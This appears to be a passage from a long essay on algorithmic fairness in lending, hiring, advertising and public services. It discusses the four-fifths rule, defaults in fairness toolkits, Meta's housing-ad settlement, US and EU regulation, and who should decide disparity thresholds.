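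*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that companies often end up in this position. If a model falls short of the best possible accuracy, other models exist that are about as accurate but make different predictions. Unless the company was lucky, one of them will probably have a smaller disparity. According to the paper, finding the least discriminatory model is hard, but finding a less discriminatory one is almost certainly possible with some effort.

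In American disparate impact cases, the plaintiff shows that a practice harms one group more, and the company can respond that the practice serves a legitimate business purpose. The plaintiff can then point to an alternative that would serve the company's goals equally well with less disparity, as *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) explains. A rejected applicant has neither the data nor the model, so she can hardly find such an alternative herself. This is a good reason to expect the company to look for one before using a model.

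The company would train many candidate models with different variables and settings, drop those that predict too poorly, and compare the disparities of the rest. A company that already trains dozens of candidates could do much of this with little extra work. It would also need to know applicants' race or estimate it from surnames and postcodes, as Meta does, and those estimates will sometimes be wrong.

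Chance can also distort the results of the search. With 1,000 applicants in each group and a selection rate of 70%, a measured gap has a standard error of about two percentage points. If the company picks the model with the smallest measured gap from a hundred candidates, that model may look several points fairer than it is. Testing it on applicants who weren't used in the search would reveal this, but the company would have to set their data aside.

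Switching from Model 1 to Model 2 also harms some people, because the lender refuses 50 more good payers in group A. They could reasonably ask why they should lose a loan when the lender gains nothing. The lender could answer that someone loses out under either model, that the order in which the models were trained is a poor way to decide who, and that under Model 1 it was refusing twice as many good payers in group B as in group A.

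Whether two models serve a company's goals "equally well" depends on how the company defines those goals. If the people in group A take out larger loans, Model 2 may earn less than Model 1 even though both are equally accurate. The company could then reject Model 2 if its goal is profit, but not if its goal is accuracy. The choice of label also limits which models get compared. A hospital that compared only models that predict medical spending would never find Obermeyer and colleagues' model, which predicts illness.

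*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* reports that by late 2024, several federal and state regulators had told companies to look for less discriminatory alternatives. Federal enforcement has since been reduced, so companies may face less risk if they don't.

### How far a firm may set its own risk appetite

There is a strong case for letting companies decide how much risk to take. A lender loses its own money when a borrower defaults, and it knows its finances better than a regulator does. A small lender that couldn't survive a bad year may sensibly refuse anyone with more than a 5% risk of default.

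Applicants also benefit when lenders use different models and cutoffs. If three lenders each wrongly refuse 30% of good payers, and their errors are independent, only 2.7% of good payers are refused by all three. If a regulator made all three use the same model and cutoff, that share would be 30%. Competition may also put prejudiced firms at a disadvantage. The economist Gary Becker argued that employers who don't discriminate can pay less for labour, because they can hire the workers whom others reject.

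This case is weaker when the harm falls on other people. Holding a legitimate transfer might take up a few minutes of a Wise employee's time but make the customer miss a rent payment. The customer can complain or move to a competitor, but a woman who never sees a job advert can do neither, because she doesn't know what she missed. Becker's argument doesn't help her either. As Lambrecht and Tucker point out, it applies when the group that faces discrimination is cheaper to hire, but women are more expensive to reach with adverts, so an employer that insists on reaching them equally pays more than its rivals.

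The case also depends on people having real alternatives. If all three lenders buy the same credit score and use similar cutoffs, their errors are no longer independent, and a good payer refused by one is likely to be refused by the others. Advertisers can also lack alternatives. Google had about 90% of the search market in March 2025, according to an estimate cited by Corpus and Koenecke, so a state agency that disliked how Google delivered its adverts had few other search engines to use.

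The law limits how a company may measure risk, even where it lets the company decide how much risk to take. Massachusetts objected to Earnest automatically refusing applicants based on immigration status and using a variable whose effects it had allegedly not tested, but not to Earnest refusing risky borrowers. A lender can set a risk limit, such as a maximum 5% chance of default, without specifying which variables to use. If two models stay within that limit and earn the same profit, the lender's risk appetite gives it no reason to prefer the one with the larger disparity.

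## How much difference between groups is tolerated

Suppose the lender in the last example launches Model 1, which approves 76% of group A and 64% of group B. To decide whether that gap is acceptable, the lender has to choose a measure, such as approvals or wrongful refusals, and a limit on the difference or ratio between groups. It also has to choose which groups to compare and, because gaps can arise by chance, how much evidence it needs before treating one as real.

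Model 1 would fail a ten-point limit on the difference in approval rates, because the gap is 12 points. It would pass a rule that the lower rate must be at least 80% of the higher one, because the lower rate (64%) is 84% of the higher one (76%). If the lender compared wrongful refusals instead, it would find that the model turns away 25% of good payers in group B and 12.5% in group A.

### The four-fifths rule

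The 80% figure comes from American employment law. In 1978 four federal agencies, among them the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the guidelines, an employer divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. The agencies generally regard a result below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact, their term for disproportionate harm to a group.

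California had used the same figure in its own guidelines a few years earlier. According to the testing consultant Dan Biddle, the state's expert panel settled on 80% as a compromise between members who wanted 70% and members who wanted 90%.

The agencies meant the rule as a rough guide to which employers to examine more closely, and the guidelines allow exceptions. A smaller gap can count as adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", while a larger one may not count if it is based on only a few applicants. An employer that passes can still lose in court, and one that fails can defend its test as job-related and necessary.

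Taken literally, the rule gives odd results. An employer that selects 98% of men and 80% of women passes, with a ratio of 0.82, even though it rejects women ten times as often. If an employer selects 2% of men and 1.5% of women, the gap is only half a percentage point, but the ratio is 0.75 and the employer fails. Comparing that employer's rejection rates instead (98% and 98.5%) would make the two groups look almost identical.

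Limiting the difference instead of the ratio has the opposite weakness. A limit of five percentage points would accept selection rates of 6% and 1%, so one group could be six times as likely to get the job. A ratio makes sense when a few people compete for something scarce and valuable, while a difference gives a better idea of how many people a disparity affects.

### From guideline to software default

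Several free toolkits for testing fairness have adopted the 0.8 figure. IBM's AI Fairness 360 has a function called disparate impact that divides one group's selection rate by another's, and IBM's online demonstration counts results between 0.8 and 1.25 as fair. The upper limit, 1 divided by 0.8, is needed because the user decides which group's rate is divided by the other's. Aequitas, from the University of Chicago, also defaults to 0.8 and applies it to error rates as well as selection rates, and the dalex package does much the same. Fairlearn, which began at Microsoft, calculates the ratio without setting a limit, and its user guide warns that people often misapply the four-fifths rule.

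In *The Four-Fifths Rule is Not Disparate Impact* (2022), Elizabeth Watkins and colleagues argue that computer scientists took one part of a legal procedure and treated it as the whole. In court, a gap in selection rates only opens the case. The court then considers the employer's justification and the available alternatives. A toolkit that reports a ratio of 0.79 as unfair and 0.81 as fair leaves out these later steps. It also treats a guide for enforcement agencies as a standard of what is right.

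The developers needed some default, and 0.8 at least has a history that users can look up. The default does little harm if a failed test only prompts someone to investigate. But the 1978 agencies chose 0.8 for hiring and had no reason to consider its effect on error rates. With Aequitas's default, two groups with false positive rates of 1% and 1.3% fail the test, while groups with rates of 33% and 40% pass. A hospital or bank that keeps the default would investigate the first gap and overlook the second, which affects far more people.

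### Why sample size matters

Whether a gap counts as statistically significant depends partly on how many people the tester has data for, as in the British face-matching tests. The table applies the same 5% limit to invented employers, each with two equally sized groups of applicants.

| Selection rates | Applicants per group | Ratio | Four-fifths rule | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
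| 98% and 80% | 1,000 | 0.82 | Passes | Yes |
| 2% and 1.5% | 1,000 | 0.75 | Fails | No |
| 50% and 45% | 100 | 0.90 | Passes | No |
| 50% and 45% | 1,000 | 0.90 | Passes | Yes |
| 20% and 10% | 50 | 0.50 | Fails | No |

The third and fourth employers select at the same rates, but only the one with more applicants has a statistically significant gap. The last employer hires one group at twice the rate of the other, but with 50 applicants in each group it could truthfully report "no statistically significant difference", which means only that the data don't rule out chance. Companies that test fewer people are more likely to be able to report this, which gives them a poor incentive to keep samples small.

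A tester can avoid this by testing whether the data rule out a gap larger than the tolerance. Suppose the limit is ten percentage points. For the employer with 1,000 applicants per group, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 0.6 to 9.4 points, so the employer passes even though the gap is statistically significant. With 100 per group, the interval runs from 9 points in one direction to 19 in the other, so the employer hasn't shown that it meets the limit. This approach puts the burden of proof on the organisation using the system, and small employers may never have enough applicants to pass.

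Comparing more groups also produces more false alarms. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) proposes a public dashboard of fairness measures and calculates that seven legally protected characteristics would require 5,040 scores. That figure is the number of orders in which seven things can be arranged. There are 127 ways to combine one or more of the characteristics, though each characteristic also divides people into several groups. Even with 127 independent comparisons and no real differences, about six would look significant at the 5% level. Somebody has to decide how many groups to test and how to allow for these false alarms.

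### Meta's limits for housing adverts

Meta is one of the few companies that have had to meet a published limit on disparity. The US government sued it in June 2022 over how it delivered housing adverts. Under the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta denied wrongdoing, paid a penalty of $115,054 and promised to build the bid-adjusting system described in the previous section.

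The agreement compares the people who see an advert with its eligible audience, meaning users who fit the advertiser's targeting and saw at least one advert on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. "Variance" is the share of an advert's showings that would have to move between groups for the two to match. If the eligible audience is half men and half women and 60% of the showings go to men, the variance is 10%.

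Meta and the government agreed in January 2023 on how many adverts had to stay within 10% and 5%. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) gives the results for May to August 2024.

| Variance limit | Target, adverts shown at least 300 times | Result | Target, adverts shown over 1,000 times | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
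| Estimated race, 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta beat every target. Guidehouse, a consulting firm that Meta proposed and paid with the government's consent, had also found that Meta exceeded them all in the first reporting period. Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) called that finding another step towards fairness in its adverts.

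These limits are looser than they may appear. If the audience is evenly split between men and women, a 10% variance gives one sex 40% of the showings and the other 60%. That is a ratio of 0.67, which would fail the four-fifths rule. A 5% variance gives a ratio of 0.82, which would pass. The limit protects small groups least. If Black users make up 12% of the eligible audience, they could get only 2% of an advert's showings and the variance would still be within 10%.

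The targets are also weaker for race than for sex. This may reflect what Meta's system could achieve rather than a view that racial gaps matter less. While the two sides were working towards the targets, Meta had to send the government monthly reports on the system's performance. Racial gaps seem harder to close. When Imana and colleagues ran adverts without the adjustment, variance by race was above 10% in all 18 tests, while variance by sex was below 5% in 15 of 18. With the adjustment, variance by race fell below 10% every time.

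Imana and colleagues found several ways Meta could meet the targets without giving more people a chance to see an advert. The agreement counts showings, so showing an advert once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly equal. Meta could also reduce showings to the favoured group without increasing them for the other group. And because every advert above the minimum size counts the same, Meta could leave the largest ones unadjusted. In a sample of political adverts, the largest 19%, the share allowed to exceed the 10% limit for race, accounted for 78.9% of all showings. The targets would have allowed Meta to choose adverts this way, but there is no evidence that it did, and housing adverts may be distributed differently.

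The baseline matters too, because the agreement weights each eligible user by how many adverts Meta showed them in the previous month. A group that received fewer adverts therefore counts for less. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, argues that fairness goals shouldn't depend on past delivery. The weighting has a practical basis, since Meta can show few adverts to someone who seldom opens the app, but some of the difference in past showings may come from the auctions that caused the problem. Ebadolahi also objects that the system covers only race and sex and ignores combinations of the two, so a shortfall among Black women could go unnoticed.

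Despite these faults, a binding limit seems to have made a difference. In the hair-product test by Imana and colleagues, the advert met the 10% limit for race only when it was labelled as housing, the one category the settlement covered.

The Justice Department announced that court oversight would last until 27 June 2026, four years after the court approved the settlement. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc* showed no extension as of November 2025. Unless the parties extended it later, the agreement has expired and Meta no longer has to meet the limits for housing adverts either.

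### A trigger in Colorado and a ratio in New York

Colorado has proposed a numerical threshold for when life insurers must investigate racial gaps. A 2021 state law bars insurers from using outside consumer data, or models based on it, in ways that discriminate unfairly. In September 2023, the state's insurance regulator published a draft testing rule for life insurers. An insurer would estimate applicants' race from their names and addresses, then compare approval rates for Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants with those for white applicants. If a gap was statistically significant and at least five percentage points, the insurer would have to test which variables were responsible. The draft had a similar 5% trigger for differences in premiums.

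This design avoids some of the four-fifths rule's problems. A tiny gap can't trigger an investigation just because the insurer has a million customers, and a large gap leads to more testing rather than an automatic verdict. But a small insurer could have a wide gap that isn't statistically significant. The draft also lets insurers allow for factors such as age and tobacco use when they compare groups. Each factor can shrink the measured gap, so choosing the factors is partly a decision about which differences between groups are legitimate. Colorado's governance rule, adopted the same year, requires life insurers to document their testing but sets no numerical limit.

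New York City requires some employers to publish differences between groups but sets no limit on them. Under Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, employers that use certain automated hiring tools must publish the results of an independent audit. For tools that select candidates, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by that of the most selected group, as in the four-fifths rule, and repeats this for combinations of sex and race. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, although the figure might help a rejected applicant sue under other laws. The approach relies on employers publishing the numbers and on applicants, journalists and lawyers reacting to them.

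### "Appropriate" accuracy in the EU

The European Union's AI Act requires systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, policing and medicine, to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy". Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, point out that the Act doesn't define "appropriate" or give a number. The European Commission uses "accuracy" to mean how well a system performs the task it was designed for, rather than the share of correct predictions, and takes into account risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

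Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues use the example of software that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, to show why choosing an acceptance level is difficult. If the software replaces a dermatologist's check-ups, it should perform better than dermatologists. If it only helps family doctors notice suspicious moles, a lower level might be enough. A provider that wants to match human performance must also decide whether to compare the software with an average doctor or the best one.

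The provider also has to decide whether every group must reach the required level or only patients as a whole, and what to do when the measurement is uncertain. Suppose the software must find 90% of melanomas, and it finds 93% overall but 88%, plus or minus six points, among patients with dark skin. The provider could report a pass overall, a fail for dark-skinned patients, or too little evidence to tell.

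In most EU product law, legislators set the goal and leave the technical detail to standards bodies. A company that follows an official standard is legally presumed to comply. Standards bodies are drafting a standard on accuracy and robustness for the AI Act, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect it to cover how to choose, measure and document metrics, not which results are acceptable.

They give several reasons. European standards bodies usually avoid hard normative questions. The Act covers so many uses that one number could hardly suit them all, and researchers don't agree on acceptable error rates even within particular fields. It may also be right for engineers on a technical committee not to answer such questions. But that leaves the decision to the provider, which has a commercial interest in the answer, unless an enforcement agency challenges it.

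Teodorescu and colleagues see the lack of numbers as a defect. They argue that because the Act doesn't address measurable fairness, companies face liability they can't assess, which deters investment. Their dashboard would show standard measures, including equal selection rates and equalized odds, and an outside body could certify the results. This would make products easier to compare, but buyers would still need to know whether, for example, a six-point difference in error rates between two groups was too large.

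### American disparate impact law in December 2026

In the United States, the legal consequences of a large gap now depend much more on who brings the case. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in employment in 1971, Congress wrote it into statute in 1991, and the Court held in 2015 that it also applies to housing. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using disparate impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". The EEOC then gave its staff until the end of September to close complaints based only on disparate impact. In December 2025, the Justice Department withdrew its disparate impact rules for organisations that receive federal money.

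An executive order can't repeal a statute or overrule the Supreme Court, so rejected job applicants and tenants can still sue. States can also enforce their own laws, as Massachusetts did against Earnest, and New Jersey adopted detailed disparate impact rules in December 2025. Borrowers' protection is less secure because the federal law on equal credit doesn't mention disparate impact, and lenders' liability for it has rested largely on regulations. In November 2025 the federal consumer finance regulator proposed removing this liability from those regulations.

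The four-fifths rule has lost much of its practical force because the agencies that wrote it to guide their own enforcement have largely stopped bringing disparate-impact cases. The rule never bound judges, and many rely more on statistical significance. A company that stops testing for disparities because federal enforcement has declined could still face a private lawsuit, and it would have no record of having looked for a problem.

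### A fixed number or a judgement in each case

A fixed number prevents a company from choosing its limit after seeing its results. Outsiders can check whether the company met the limit, and staff who find a larger gap don't have to persuade their managers that it matters. A fixed number also takes little work to apply, which helps a regulator that supervises thousands of companies.

Gaps of the same size can do very different amounts of harm. A five-point gap between groups in missed cancers could lead to deaths, while the same gap in who sees an advert for running shoes hardly matters. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues conclude that uniform thresholds can't work across everything the AI Act covers. That seems right, but it doesn't rule out a separate threshold for each use, such as the one Meta has for housing adverts.

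A limit can also become a target. An employer whose test has a ratio of 0.81 may see no reason to look for one with a ratio of 0.95, even if it would cost the same. American law formally addresses this by letting plaintiffs point to less discriminatory alternatives, whatever the ratio. A company that has to meet a number will also look for the cheapest way to do it, which may not help anyone, as Imana and colleagues showed.

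People who judge each case separately can consider the stakes, the reasons for a gap and what would be lost by reducing it. This works well when they have time, expertise and some independence. When they lack these, their decisions tend to favour whoever already runs the system. The British police chiefs, for instance, weighed bias against lost leads and went back to the cutoff that suited their investigators.

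The two approaches work better together. A numerical threshold should trigger an inquiry, and the outcome should then be a matter of judgement, as the 1978 agencies intended and Colorado's draft proposed. The threshold should depend on the use, and limiting both the ratio and the difference helps, since each limit catches gaps that the other misses. Above all, the organisation should commit to the threshold before testing. A lender that had promised to investigate any gap of more than ten percentage points in approval rates would have to explain Model 1's gap. If it waited for the results before choosing, it could pick the four-fifths rule and report that the model had passed.

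## Why the choices go unquestioned, and who is entitled to make them

A lender can commit to a threshold before testing only if someone there has noticed that it has one to choose. Often nobody has, for reasons ranging from how developers think about fairness to how governments buy software. Those reasons affect who could make the choices well, which is a separate question from who has the right to make them.

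### What practitioners report

*Improving fairness in machine learning systems* (2018) was the first systematic research on how companies handle fairness. Holstein and colleagues interviewed 35 practitioners from 25 product teams at ten large companies and surveyed a wider group of 267. Academics were then concentrating on fairness measures and ways to adjust models. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos, 2025) reports that practitioners in the study cared more about collecting better data and about how to audit products while knowing little about their users' demographics.

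Much has changed since then. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of practitioners published up to August 2025. In the early studies, many developers had never heard of fairness toolkits, and teams usually tested for bias only after a public complaint or because one employee pushed for it. Since 2023, many teams have had regular procedures. For example, Madaio and colleagues found in 2024 that data scientists and product managers were adapting fairness checklists to their own work, which earlier studies had seldom found.

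But more than 120 of the 161 papers reported that even staff responsible for this work often lacked the expertise for it, and more than 120 reported that companies gave it a lower priority than building and launching products. Most of this evidence is self-reported by practitioners. Of the studies, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. People who agree to be interviewed about fairness probably care about it more than their colleagues do, so these problems may be worse than reported.

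### Judgements that look like engineering

Many developers think of fairness as a technical property. When Boufaied and colleagues asked 26 practitioners what fairness meant, 12 talked about balanced or accurate data, ten about how the model behaves, and only four about ethical responsibility. (Some gave more than one answer.) One said of a Covid-19 dataset that "if accuracy is greater than 80%, then the model is fair". Someone who regards a disparity as a defect in the data will try to collect more data, and may never ask how large a disparity is acceptable.

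The software can encourage this view by scoring and classifying a case in one step, which makes a label such as "high risk" look like a factual finding. Lagioia, Rovatti and Sartor (2022), in *Algorithmic fairness through group parities?*, distinguish scoring a case from classifying it and from deciding what to do about it. A score is a factual estimate, while classifying a patient as "high risk" is a practical step that triggers tests or treatment.

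Toolkits can also hide the judgement. Deng and colleagues cite research in which many practitioners ran all the fairness measures in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to argue that their model was fair. Since the measures conflict, a team that runs enough of them will usually find one that its model passes.

### Divided responsibility and missing data

A recruiter who buys software that scores job applicants may assume that the provider has already found a sensible cutoff, while the provider assumes that the recruiter will choose one suited to the job. Both assumptions are reasonable, but when both are made, nobody chooses the cutoff. Something like this happened with Amazon's face-matching service. Amazon insists that customers set the cutoff, although it supplies one.

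Eleven interviewees in *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) complained that the industry relies too much on good faith and assumptions. Deng and colleagues report that it is often unclear who in a company is responsible for keeping the documentation, and that teams building on another company's model know little about how its makers chose the data.

Even a team that wants to compare groups may not know who belongs to which. Rules on collecting demographic data limit what it can record, and some developers remove more of the data themselves. One of Boufaied's interviewees had removed gender and city from a model and found it "more fair without them". If a team also deletes those details from its test records, it can no longer check whether the model is fairer.

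Some practitioners interviewed for *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (2025) couldn't use publicly available tests because their company had promised not to share customers' data. Others said that their organisations didn't support them in using such tests, or discouraged it. Privacy is a good reason not to record everyone's race or religion, but a company without data on groups will never find that it has exceeded its disparity tolerance, so it has little reason to set one.

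### Deadlines and revenue

Practitioners in *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) said deadlines, funding expectations and performance targets led them to "move fast and scale" even when this conflicted with their ideas of fairness. Thirteen interviewees in *Trust and Transparency in AI* described a rush to introduce AI without properly considering the risks. According to Deng and colleagues, start-ups struggle most because they are trying to survive and have no specialist teams.

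A participant in *Beyond the principle-practice gap* (2026) said, "we still need to drive revenue first". The study found that harm to workers carried more weight when it also threatened a company's income, legal position or reputation. A harm people don't notice, such as never being shown a job advert, threatens none of these.

Changing a cutoff from 0.5 to 0.3 takes a few seconds, but finding out how each kind of error affects people takes much longer, and a product can launch without that research. A team that is behind schedule therefore skips the research and keeps whatever number it already has.

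### The fear of a written record

A lender that records its decision to accept a 12-point gap in approval rates creates a document that a future plaintiff could quote. It can avoid creating one by never discussing the gap.

A record of these choices could look bad whatever was chosen. In *Fair-Enough AI*, Bambauer and Zarsky (2025) draw on the psychologist Philip Tetlock's idea of "taboo trade-offs", meaning trade-offs that people find repugnant to make at all. Giving up accuracy for equality, or accepting more errors in one group to reduce them in another, is likely to anger somebody. Bambauer and Zarsky argue that lawmakers make this worse by refusing to say which kind of fairness matters most and then criticising companies for whichever kind they neglect.

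This explanation is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. Researchers mostly talk to engineers, who may not know what the lawyers advised. *Fairness-in-the-Workflow* (2025), for instance, covered practitioners at large technology companies but no one from their legal teams.

Some evidence points the other way. Deng and colleagues found that practitioners often cite legal risk to persuade managers to pay for fairness work, and that documentation has become more common. One of Boufaied's interviewees worked on a team that logged its fairness discussions in project-tracking software and reported results by gender, age and region. Avoiding the subject also carries legal risks. Massachusetts, for example, accused Earnest of failing to test its lending models. Fear of litigation may therefore affect what companies write down more than whether they write anything. For example, a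 report can list error rates for every group without naming who decided they were acceptable.

### Procurement as policy

Another reason governments don't question these choices is that they often buy AI systems the way they buy equipment. Mulligan and Bamberger (2019) argue in *Procurement as Policy* that an agency that does this is buying policy without realising it. They report that most agencies have no say in a system's cutoffs or in its balance between false positives and false negatives.

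When an American federal agency makes policy, it normally has to publish a proposal, consider public comments and give reasons that a court can review. It does not have to invite comments on contracts. Procurement law focuses on issues like price and fair competition between bidders, and generally only a losing bidder can challenge the result. A rival software company can therefore complain that the agency scored its bid wrongly, but a person whom the software wrongly flags has no part in the process.

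In 2002 the US Department of Agriculture barred several grocery stores from accepting food stamps after a computer system flagged large purchases made minutes apart and payments in whole dollars as suspicious. The shops served East African Muslims, and a reporter, Florangela Davila, found innocent explanations for these patterns. Women often shopped in twos and threes. Families without cars bought a lot at once, sometimes a whole goat, and customers ordered halal meat by the dollar rather than by the pound. These explanations don't rule out fraud, but somebody had decided to judge every shop by one model of normal shopping, and Mulligan and Bamberger regard that as a policy decision.

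Mulligan and Bamberger's other main example is Wisconsin's use of COMPAS in sentencing. The state said that the software compared each offender with a norm group of the same sex. Northpointe says that agencies choose their own norm groups, so Wisconsin may formally have made this choice itself, but Mulligan and Bamberger found no evidence that the state had ever deliberated about it. When the case reached the US Supreme Court in 2017, even the federal government's lawyers said it was unclear how COMPAS accounted for gender.

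The researchers Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman tested how much agencies knew by sending records requests to 42 of them in 23 states. Only Allegheny County could supply both its algorithm and substantial detail about how it was developed. Most agencies had no record of what problem the model was supposed to solve or how to judge its success. The results appeared in 2018, and agencies may keep better records now.

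Mulligan and Bamberger offer three explanations for this approach to buying software. Officials see software as a tool for carrying out a task somebody else has already defined. They also know they have little ability to assess it, because providers keep much of the code secret and few agencies have staff with the necessary expertise. *AI Adoption Across Mission-Driven Organizations (2025)* found the same lack of expertise in organisations that couldn't match private-sector salaries, where non-specialists usually evaluated the products. Finally, officials may believe that the choices inside a system don't legally count as policy. The US tax authority has described its predictive modelling as "internal enforcement policy" that needs no public feedback.

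If agencies had to follow the full policymaking procedure for every technical setting, most would come to a halt. Mulligan and Bamberger would reserve it for design choices that restrict an agency's later discretion or that depend on values. Under that test, engineers could still choose the number of decision trees in a fraud model, but the cutoff for an investigation would have to go through the full procedure.

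### An argument for public authority

If nobody has consciously made a choice, it is natural to ask who should have. One answer is a public body, such as a legislature, a regulator or an accountable official. The argument for it has four premises:

1. The choice distributes harm among people.
2. Reasonable people disagree about how to distribute it.
3. The people harmed did not consent to the choice.
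4. Anyone who imposes harm on people without their consent owes them a justification.

It is supposed to follow that a body answerable to everyone affected should make the choice, or at least set its limits.

One objection to the first premise is that almost every business decision distributes harm. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) discusses a system that Amazon used in 2016 to decide which neighbourhoods got free same-day delivery. The share of white residents who lived in a qualifying area was more than double the share of Black residents. Narayanan thinks democratic politics, which for him includes public debate as well as elections, should settle how much disparity to accept and who gets to decide. Slow parcels don't seem to justify public control of a shop, however, so the argument is limited to serious harms, such as losing a home, an income or one's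 freedom.

Some disputed choices are simply mistakes, which counts against the second premise. Bambauer and Zarsky think that hospitals could probably have replaced medical spending as a measure of illness without making their software less fair in any other way, and correcting an error like that doesn't require a vote. They contrast this case with a court that must choose among three risk tools. The first is fairly accurate but more often overstates the risk for Black and male defendants. The second has no such gap but makes slightly more errors about everyone. The third is accurate and has no gap, but needs more sensitive personal data. People can reasonably prefer any of the three.

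Bambauer and Zarsky use this disagreement to reach the opposite conclusion. If the law doesn't rank the kinds of fairness, they argue, almost any conscientious choice should count as "fair enough", provided that the tool isn't needlessly bad in some respect. This is a serious challenge because it starts from the same premise. But a choice can be reasonable even if the person making it isn't entitled to make it. Neighbours may reasonably disagree about where to put a playground, but that doesn't entitle the builder to decide for them. Bambauer and Zarsky are more convincing when they point out that a developer has to choose something while lawmakers say nothing.

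The third premise may still hold in lending, even though applicants choose to apply. A woman who agrees to a credit check hasn't agreed that a default is nine times as bad as wrongly refusing her, since nobody has told her about the ratio. Her agreement also means less if every lender uses the same score. A deeper problem is that public authority doesn't supply the missing consent, because most people never individually consented to the laws they live under. But it can give them a share in the decision and a way to change it.

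The fourth premise may be true without supporting the conclusion. A lender could justify its cutoff to applicants by publishing its reasons, with no public body involved. But if reasonable people disagree, no set of reasons will satisfy all of them. The argument needs a further premise, that when reasons can't settle a dispute, the people affected are owed a fair procedure in which they have a say. That premise is much more persuasive when those people can't take their business elsewhere.

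Fair procedures can also produce results that advocates of fairness dislike. Narayanan notes that redistribution is broadly unpopular with the American public. In a 2022 survey described by Deng and colleagues, AI practitioners were more likely than the public to put fairness ahead of performance, while the public gave more priority to safety and privacy. Letting a majority make these choices could therefore leave minorities worse off, which is one reason to keep discrimination law as a limit on what the majority may choose.

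### The case for each candidate

Providers have the best claim to knowledge. They know where their model tends to go wrong, and they can test it on far more people than a single customer can. The maker of the hospital software checked it on 3.7 million patients, while the original research had fewer than 50,000. Providers' knowledge of people's lives is more limited. In one case in *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, a development team decided against using photographs, which frontline practitioners supported, because of the "risk of harm" to workers. The team weighed the harm and may have been right, but it overruled people closer to the problem.

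One reason to let deployers set cutoffs is that they know the context. Lagioia and colleagues imagine a hospital that tests any patient with more than a 20% chance of a disease, and a company that blocks a credit card only when the chance of fraud is above 85%. If the scores are calibrated, the hospital treats a missed illness as four times as bad as a needless test, while the card company treats blocking an innocent customer as nearly six times as bad as missing a fraud. No provider could choose one cutoff that suited both. Lagioia and colleagues consider it a political choice whether and how to equalise results between groups, so they want competent human decision-makers to make it under appropriate scrutiny, using systems that providers have designed to let them adjust the settings openly. This is a good division of labour if the deployer is competent, but the evidence on procurement gives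 some reason to doubt that.

Legislatures and regulators have the best claim to legitimacy, and they can settle disputes that no company could. American health insurers once charged sick people more because they cost more. The Affordable Care Act barred insurers from considering existing illnesses, so healthier customers now help to pay for sicker ones. An insurer that had done this alone would probably have attracted sick customers and lost healthy ones to its rivals. But legislatures often avoid such decisions. Bambauer and Zarsky point out that the EU's 144-page AI Act requires accuracy, privacy and protection against bias without ranking them.

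The people affected bear the consequences of errors, and they often know things that nobody else does. Any regular customer of the East African shops could have explained the whole-dollar payments. Affected people can also say how bad an error is. Narayanan describes a survey by Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson, who asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various periods in jail. Respondents considered even short jail stays so harmful that detention would be justified only for someone with an extremely high risk of committing a serious crime. Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing tool could identify such people.

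It is harder to say who should speak for those affected. Opposite kinds of error harm defendants and future victims of crime, and the future victims don't know they will be victims. According to Deng and colleagues, companies that consult users at all tend to do so late, when the main features are finished and users can only report problems.

### The institution around the cutoff

Narayanan thinks most of this debate starts with the wrong question. In his view, we can learn little about whether an institution treats people justly from whether its algorithm is fair. Even if COMPAS had shown no racial disparity, courts would still have been locking people up for crimes they might commit, which would still have drawn strong objections.

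Narayanan's best example is hiring software. Testers found that one product, Retorio, gave the same video of an applicant a much higher score after they digitally added a bookshelf or a pair of glasses. Providers advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but Narayanan knows of none that has allowed an independent test of whether its product predicts performance at work. Passing a bias audit doesn't show that it does. Software that scored applicants at random would, on average, have equal selection rates and equal error rates for every group, so it would be fair by both measures even though its scores couldn't predict performance.

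This is a good reason to ask whether a system should exist before arguing about its settings. The settings still matter, since even a reformed court or welfare office would have to draw lines somewhere, and Narayanan himself calls the choice of threshold highly significant.

He also draws a practical lesson from the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued in 1959 that officials can't rank their values in the abstract but discover them only by comparing specific policies. If Lindblom was right, asking a minister how many times worse a missed case is than a false alarm will produce a meaningless number. Showing her what would happen at five different cutoffs, as the National Physical Laboratory's figures do for face matching, gives her a choice she can make.

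### A private lender

The lender from the earlier examples refuses anyone with more than a 10% risk of default. It has a good claim to decide how much money it is willing to lose, because the money is its own and most applicants can try another lender.

The lender has a weaker claim to decide how much an applicant's loss should count, or how large a gap between groups is acceptable, because it doesn't bear that loss and has a financial interest in giving it little weight. Legislators and regulators should make these decisions. They already forbid lenders to use certain facts about applicants, and they could also set the size of gap that triggers an investigation, while leaving the lender to choose its own cutoff.

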